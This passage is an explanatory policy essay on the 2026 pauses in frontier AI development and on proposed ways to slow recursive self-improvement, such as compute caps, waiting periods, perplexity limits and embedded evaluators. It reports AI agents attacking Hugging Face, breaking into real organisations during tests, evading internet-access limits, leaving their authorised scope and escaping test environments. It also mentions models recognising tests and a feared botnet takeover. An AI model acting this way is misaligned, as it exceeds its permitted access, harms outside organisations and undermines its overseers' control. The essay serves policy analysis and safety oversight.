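| August, OpenAI | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, and the largest planned training run of this kind | The first resumed after two weeks, the largest run on 28 August |
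| August, Anthropic | Claude models had broken into three real organisations during faulty security tests | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | The training environments were out of use for several weeks |
| September, OpenAI | An agent in training had got round limits on its internet access | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | OpenAI gave no end date |
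| September, OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The release planned for October | OpenAI shelved the model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

The Hugging Face attack took place in July, during a security evaluation that failed to contain the agents. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August and used the time to harden its models' training environments, according to Campus Technology. The pause covered one stage of training on one group of models, so much of the company's other research could continue. Even if a company stopped completely for two weeks, it would lose only about 4% of a year's progress.

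Anthropic disclosed its own incidents at the end of July and described its response on 31 August. It stopped all external cybersecurity evaluations but withdrew only the higher-risk training environments. It took these steps about two weeks before Dario Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. After stopping the training run in which the agent had evaded its limits, it said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to that agent, which had contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press linked the decision to incidents over the summer, in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That condition requires no particular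 test result, so nobody outside the company can check whether OpenAI has met it.

OpenAI was releasing models again within about a month. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6 Cyber followed in early November and the GPT-6.2 models on 17 November. These dates don't show when the paused training restarted, because OpenAI may have trained some of the models before September. But OpenAI's researchers had agents do far more work in October than in September, so either the ban on tool use ended quickly or it covered only a few unreleased models.

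OpenAI has since worked to stop agents from leaving the area they are supposed to stay in, the problem behind most of these pauses. It had GPT-6 Cyber and other models attack its own isolated test environments, and it patched the routes they used to get out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) also reports a test in which the model came across a vulnerable service that was off limits. It left the service alone in 99.93% of trials without safety instructions and in every trial with them. At the lower rate, agents that came across such a service 10,000 times a day would still fail to leave it alone about seven times.

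## The arguments over slowing down, and what a slowdown would have to limit

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and each company set its own terms. People who want AI development to slow down ask for a slowdown that lasts months or years, with rules that apply to every developer and someone outside the companies to check that they comply. They disagree about what the rules should limit. A rule that only kept companies from training bigger models would leave much of the self-improvement loop running, because companies can also improve their models through better design.

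### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major developer did. In 2025 the institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety reported on it.

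The next appeal came from inside the companies and asked for much less. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown rather than start one. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers' premise was that nobody yet has the technical or political means to deliberately slow the whole frontier.

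Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a slowdown itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. And OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. By "pacing" he meant giving safety work time to keep up while training continues, and he proposed three steps:

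1. Outside evaluators such as METR work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They need the government's help, because competition law may forbid some of these agreements.
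3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for a deal with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all expressed support within two days, but they endorsed less than the headlines suggested. Altman promised to match the first step. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reported that he also said pacing did not mean stopping, only progressing more slowly than possible. Musk wrote "Dario is right" without naming a policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he then said research itself was unlikely to slow, though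 companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would not limit recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies.

On 30 November both leading companies published more detailed plans. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Under the pacing part, the government could block the training or release of a model that had passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would raise these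 limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the plans differ mainly in who decides. Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman rely on an agreement among companies and name no one to verify it and no penalty for breaking it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe applications. They acknowledge that the political will for this agreement doesn't exist. A 2023 draft, *An international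 treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

### The case against slowing down

President Trump is the most powerful opponent of a slowdown. Two days after Amodei's first essay, he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Later in September, he told the United Nations that America would "only encourage superintelligence". His two main arguments are that whichever country wins in AI wins everything, and that companies will be careful because a disaster would ruin them.

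The second argument is weak because a company can lose no more than it is worth, however much damage it does to everyone else, but it keeps a large part of the gain if it gets to a powerful system first. It can therefore be rational for the company to take a risk that is bad for the public.

One possible answer to Trump's question about industry leaders comes from the economist George Stigler, cited by The New Indian Express, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Large AI companies could afford evaluators and audits more easily than a new competitor. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown was genuine and told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to go full speed ahead. Since then, Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model from November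 to January. But its share price rose 15.9% on the day it announced this, which does not suggest that investors expected the delay to cost much.

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that the risks of weak recursion don't justify a ban, since the same capabilities bring both the dangers and the benefits. A model that could help design a pathogen could also help design a medicine. The software flaws a model finds were already there, and hostile states may already know about them. He compares the fear of self-improvement with the climate movement, which in his view drifted from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use.

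Ball still supports embedded evaluators, incident reports, strict security and audits. He also wants laws to stop companies from handing control of development to AI. He and Amodei agree on most of the rules, but not on whether to limit research that people still direct. A waiting period before a new model is allowed to help with research would also limit research directed by people.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper also published in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, goes further and treats AI as a technology like electricity, whose economic effects take decades because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. On this view, drastic measures against superintelligence would do serious harm if AI turned out to be normal, and governments should instead make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse. METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't contradict the claim about slow adoption,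 since METR measured how fast the models improve. But slow adoption across the economy would not by itself prevent a company from automating its own research.

### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense because developers could not have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant degree, so developers could have learned little about such behaviour by studying them. Today's models do show these problems. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the danger.

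By the same reasoning, work on today's models may reveal little about models several generations later. If so, extra time is most valuable just before models reach the dangerous level, and nobody knows where that level is. Ball adds that safety researchers need capable AI to monitor agents, improve security and study how models work, so a slowdown would also delay their tools. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agrees that AI will help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts that this work will keep up with a full acceleration in pre-training, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He also expects today's methods of checking models to work less well as models get better at recognising tests.

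Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, each year of delay would also lead to deaths. Suppose a one-year delay led to 10 million. Counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 10 million / 8 billion, or about 0.13 percentage points. It would easily meet that threshold if the risk is 10% and a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, but not if the risk is only one in ten thousand. This calculation assumes that the extra time makes AI safer, so it supports a slowdown with a research plan more strongly than one without.

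### Competitors at home and in China

In July Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could afford to brake alone. Whether this is really a prisoner's dilemma matters, because the remedy depends on it. In this made-up example, each number is what an outcome is worth to the company choosing:

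| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone pays well | 5 | 2 |
| Race, if racing alone is dangerous | 3 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, a company does better by racing whatever the other does, so even perfect monitoring won't help unless cheating brings a penalty. If racing alone is worth only 3, because an unsafe AI may also harm the winner, each company prefers to slow down if the other does too, and should do so if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Inspectors could then bring about a slowdown just by raising each company's confidence in the other.

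A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, similarly analyses the race between a leader and a laggard. The result depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In "Trust", both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The newspaper reads Amodei's plan as a response to Subversion, because he wants to keep advanced chips from China during the slowdown. But according to the preprint, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and taking away its chips does not change that view. When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, he makes winning seem more valuable, which makes agreement harder.

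Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he wants an extra year or two. If American companies alone slowed down that much and Chinese developers kept their pace, the Americans would lose their lead before that time was up. Chinese progress might slow as well, because followers learn from the leaders' methods and train on the output of their models. Amodei wants to restrict that kind of copying as well as chips. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, especially since a country that can catch up may not be able to push the frontier much further.

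The chip controls also make the third step harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. thezvi asks him whether he would support one that included every relevant country. If he would, his dispute with MIRI is largely about what is politically possible, and if he wouldn't, it is about whether companies can build superintelligence safely at all.

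### A cap that design can outgrow

The simplest rule for a slowdown is a cap on training compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP per model. It would work well if progress came only from bigger training runs. But better design keeps raising effective compute under a fixed cap:

effective compute after t years = cap × gᵗ

where g is the yearly gain from design. At 3× a year, a run at the cap is worth 3³ = 27 times as much after three years. To keep effective compute where it started, regulators would have to lower the cap to match:

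| Yearly gain from design | Value of a run at the cap after three years | Cap that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 27× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6× | 216× | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10× | 1,000× | 10²³ FLOP |

AI that speeds up research makes the problem worse. Doubling the pace of design squares the yearly gain, so 3× becomes 9×, and the gain over three years under the cap rises from 27× to 729×. Even a cap that falls on a fixed schedule would then be too high.

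However, Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that many design gains grow with compute, so a cap on compute would hold back design too. Suppose part of the measured progress comes from older methods that become twice as valuable whenever compute grows tenfold. Training runs that grow 5× a year grow 125-fold in three years, which alone would make those methods about 4.3 times as valuable. A cap would prevent that gain, leaving three-year design progress of about 6× (27 / 4.3) at the slower rate and about 50× (216 / 4.3) at 6× a year.

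A cap therefore probably does more than the simple formula implies, but it wouldn't stop all progress. Its effect also depends on where regulators set it. Under a cap at the size of today's largest training runs, companies could still use every method that works up to that size and look for new ones that scale better. A cap far below that would take away gains companies already have, as MIRI's supporters might want, but it would also prevent companies from retraining some current models.

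A cap on each model's training compute would also leave most of the self-improvement loop unrestricted, because experiments use far more of a developer's research compute than final training runs do. A company could use the chips freed by the cap to run experiments or research agents, or to let finished models reason for longer. The cap would at least have to count reinforcement learning and the compute used to make synthetic training data, or developers could shift compute to them.

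### Whether a pause stores up a jump

Critics of a pause warn that chips and ideas would pile up until it ended, and that AI would then improve in one dangerous leap. If the supply of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the world will have about 36 times as many after a three-year pause. Suppose a company then devotes the same share of them to one training run as it did before. If better designs also make compute three times as effective each year, or 27 times over three years, that run would have about 970 times (36 × 27) the effective compute of the last run before the pause.

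That is still less than the 3,375-fold increase (125 × 27) that the old trends would have produced by then. The cap would have delayed progress, but people would have lost the chance to study the models in between. A sudden jump of this size may be more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years.

Governments could avoid the jump by raising the cap in steps, if the agreement lasted until the final step. If it collapsed before then, everything that had piled up would become usable at once. Companies might also buy fewer chips during a pause, though they would still want many chips to serve customers. The design gains are harder to limit, since research on small models could continue. MIRI's ban on research addresses these gains, and without new designs the 970 falls to 36.

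### Limits on research

A government could limit experiment compute instead of training runs. How well this would work depends on how easily agents can replace experiments, which is measured by an elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could not determine precisely. If a company's agents have raised its research labour tenfold, the standard formula with equal weights implies that halving its experiment compute would reduce research effort by 48% at an elasticity of 0.5, but by only 11% at 2.58. So people who think limited compute will prevent an explosion should expect this rule to work, while those who fear an explosion on existing chips should expect agents to work around it.

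Inspectors would also struggle to tell experiments from other work. The same chip can run an experiment in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

MIRI's draft would ban the research itself. The ban would cover new designs whether people or agents found them, and it would work even if compute turned out to matter little. It would also be by far the most intrusive rule. Ideas can be stored on a laptop, a small group can test some of them on modest hardware, and much research makes today's models safer or cheaper as well as more capable. Someone would have to decide which projects count as dangerous, and the answer might change as researchers learned more.

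Amodei proposes a narrower speed limit, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic has started with 14 days, and Amodei says it may wait longer in future, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

A simple model shows what such a wait might do. Suppose that all of the growth in AI's research ability comes from AI, and that without a wait it would grow at a rate a. With a wait of length τ, the work at any moment depends on the AI of τ ago, so the growth rate λ satisfies

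λ = a · e^(−λτ)

| Wait before use in research | Ability that would double in 5 months | Ability that would double in 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 60 days | 6.2 months | 2.0 months |
| 90 days | 6.8 months | 2.4 months |

The waiting period barely slows a loop running at about today's speed, but it slows a faster loop much more. It is therefore a sensible precaution against a runaway process but a poor way to slow progress now. The model leaves out training time, which already delays each round. It also leaves out progress from other causes. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, so a waiting period would not affect most of it. A company could also get around the rule by developing a series of slightly better models, none of which was "much more capable" than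 the last.

### Limits on what models can do

A limit on capability applies no matter how a company reached that capability, so there is no need to choose between limiting compute and limiting design. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed in a country or worldwide. Such a limit needs a measure of capability that different companies will accept.

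On 22 November Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text or code it has not seen, as an AI safety metric. OpenAI reports its logarithm, and lower is better. The scores below come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next word or word fragment was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76, and would be around 50% where OpenAI expects the next big change.

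Pachocki wants companies to promise not to pass a common limit until they have reached a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that he did not say where the first limit should be.

A METR employee who uses the name Tenobrus, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, would rather limit perplexity than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But perplexity measures only pre-training. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all the gains OpenAI made from reasoning models between the two. Scores also depend on the test data and on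 how a model divides text into pieces. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurement because it tests on its internal code. A shared limit would require an independent group to keep a secret test set and run every company's models on it, alongside tests of what the models can do after full training.

### Checking that everyone complies

Arms control has mostly limited things that the other side could see. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It did not ban underground tests, which they could not detect. Amodei offers the SALT agreements on missiles as a model for limiting the speed of self-improvement. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody has an instrument that measures a company's rate of self-improvement from outside.

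| Limit | What gets past it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Better design and longer thinking | Count chips and inspect data centres |
| Experiment and inference compute | More efficient experiments, research that passes for other work | Read the company's usage records |
| Dangerous research | Small secret projects, methods people already know | Inspect laboratories and protect informants |
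| Waiting period | Research by people and older models | Check who used the new model and when |
| Perplexity | Reinforcement learning and longer thinking | Run an independent test |

Large training runs are the easiest to check because they need many chips and a lot of power. Checking any other limit in the table requires someone to look inside the company. This is the argument for embedded evaluators, who would not slow anything down themselves but could check almost any promise. They could also require a company to report how much of its research AI does, as METR did at Anthropic. But thezvi complains that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's redacted report had the same problem, and a rival government would trust such a report even less than an outside researcher does.

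A workable agreement would probably need several of these limits. A training cap would slow the largest runs, a capability test would show when better design had made the cap inadequate, and evaluators would look for work that neither measure covered. If regulators had to choose only one limit, they would have to give up either enforceability or coverage of the self-improvement loop.

### What governments had done by December 2026

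No American law yet limits recursive self-improvement, but the government has already delayed models for other reasons. According to Fortune, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted versions.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls and an outside auditor. Amodei says it supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue, both of which Amodei welcomed.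 The channel and the dialogue could build some of the trust an agreement would need, but neither government has accepted a limit on its developers.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger measure, a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Its supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Casar said the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

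Representative Ro Khanna announced a similar plan to temporarily ban AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. If courts took "without human input" literally, the ban would cover strong recursion but not weak recursion, which includes everything METR measured at Anthropic. A company could comply by having a person approve each step, even if that person understood little of it.

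Two milder bills have support from both parties. The Frontier Act would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* describes the other, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have a federal testing centre track how much AI research AI systems do on their own. The centre could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work no person reviews, and would test new models directly for research ability. Participation would be voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could decline.

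Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass lapses in early January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They will have more allies, because the Democrats made large gains in the House and Senate in November. Some lawmakers want a Senate committee on AI, and the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research. Trump can still veto any bill that Congress passes.
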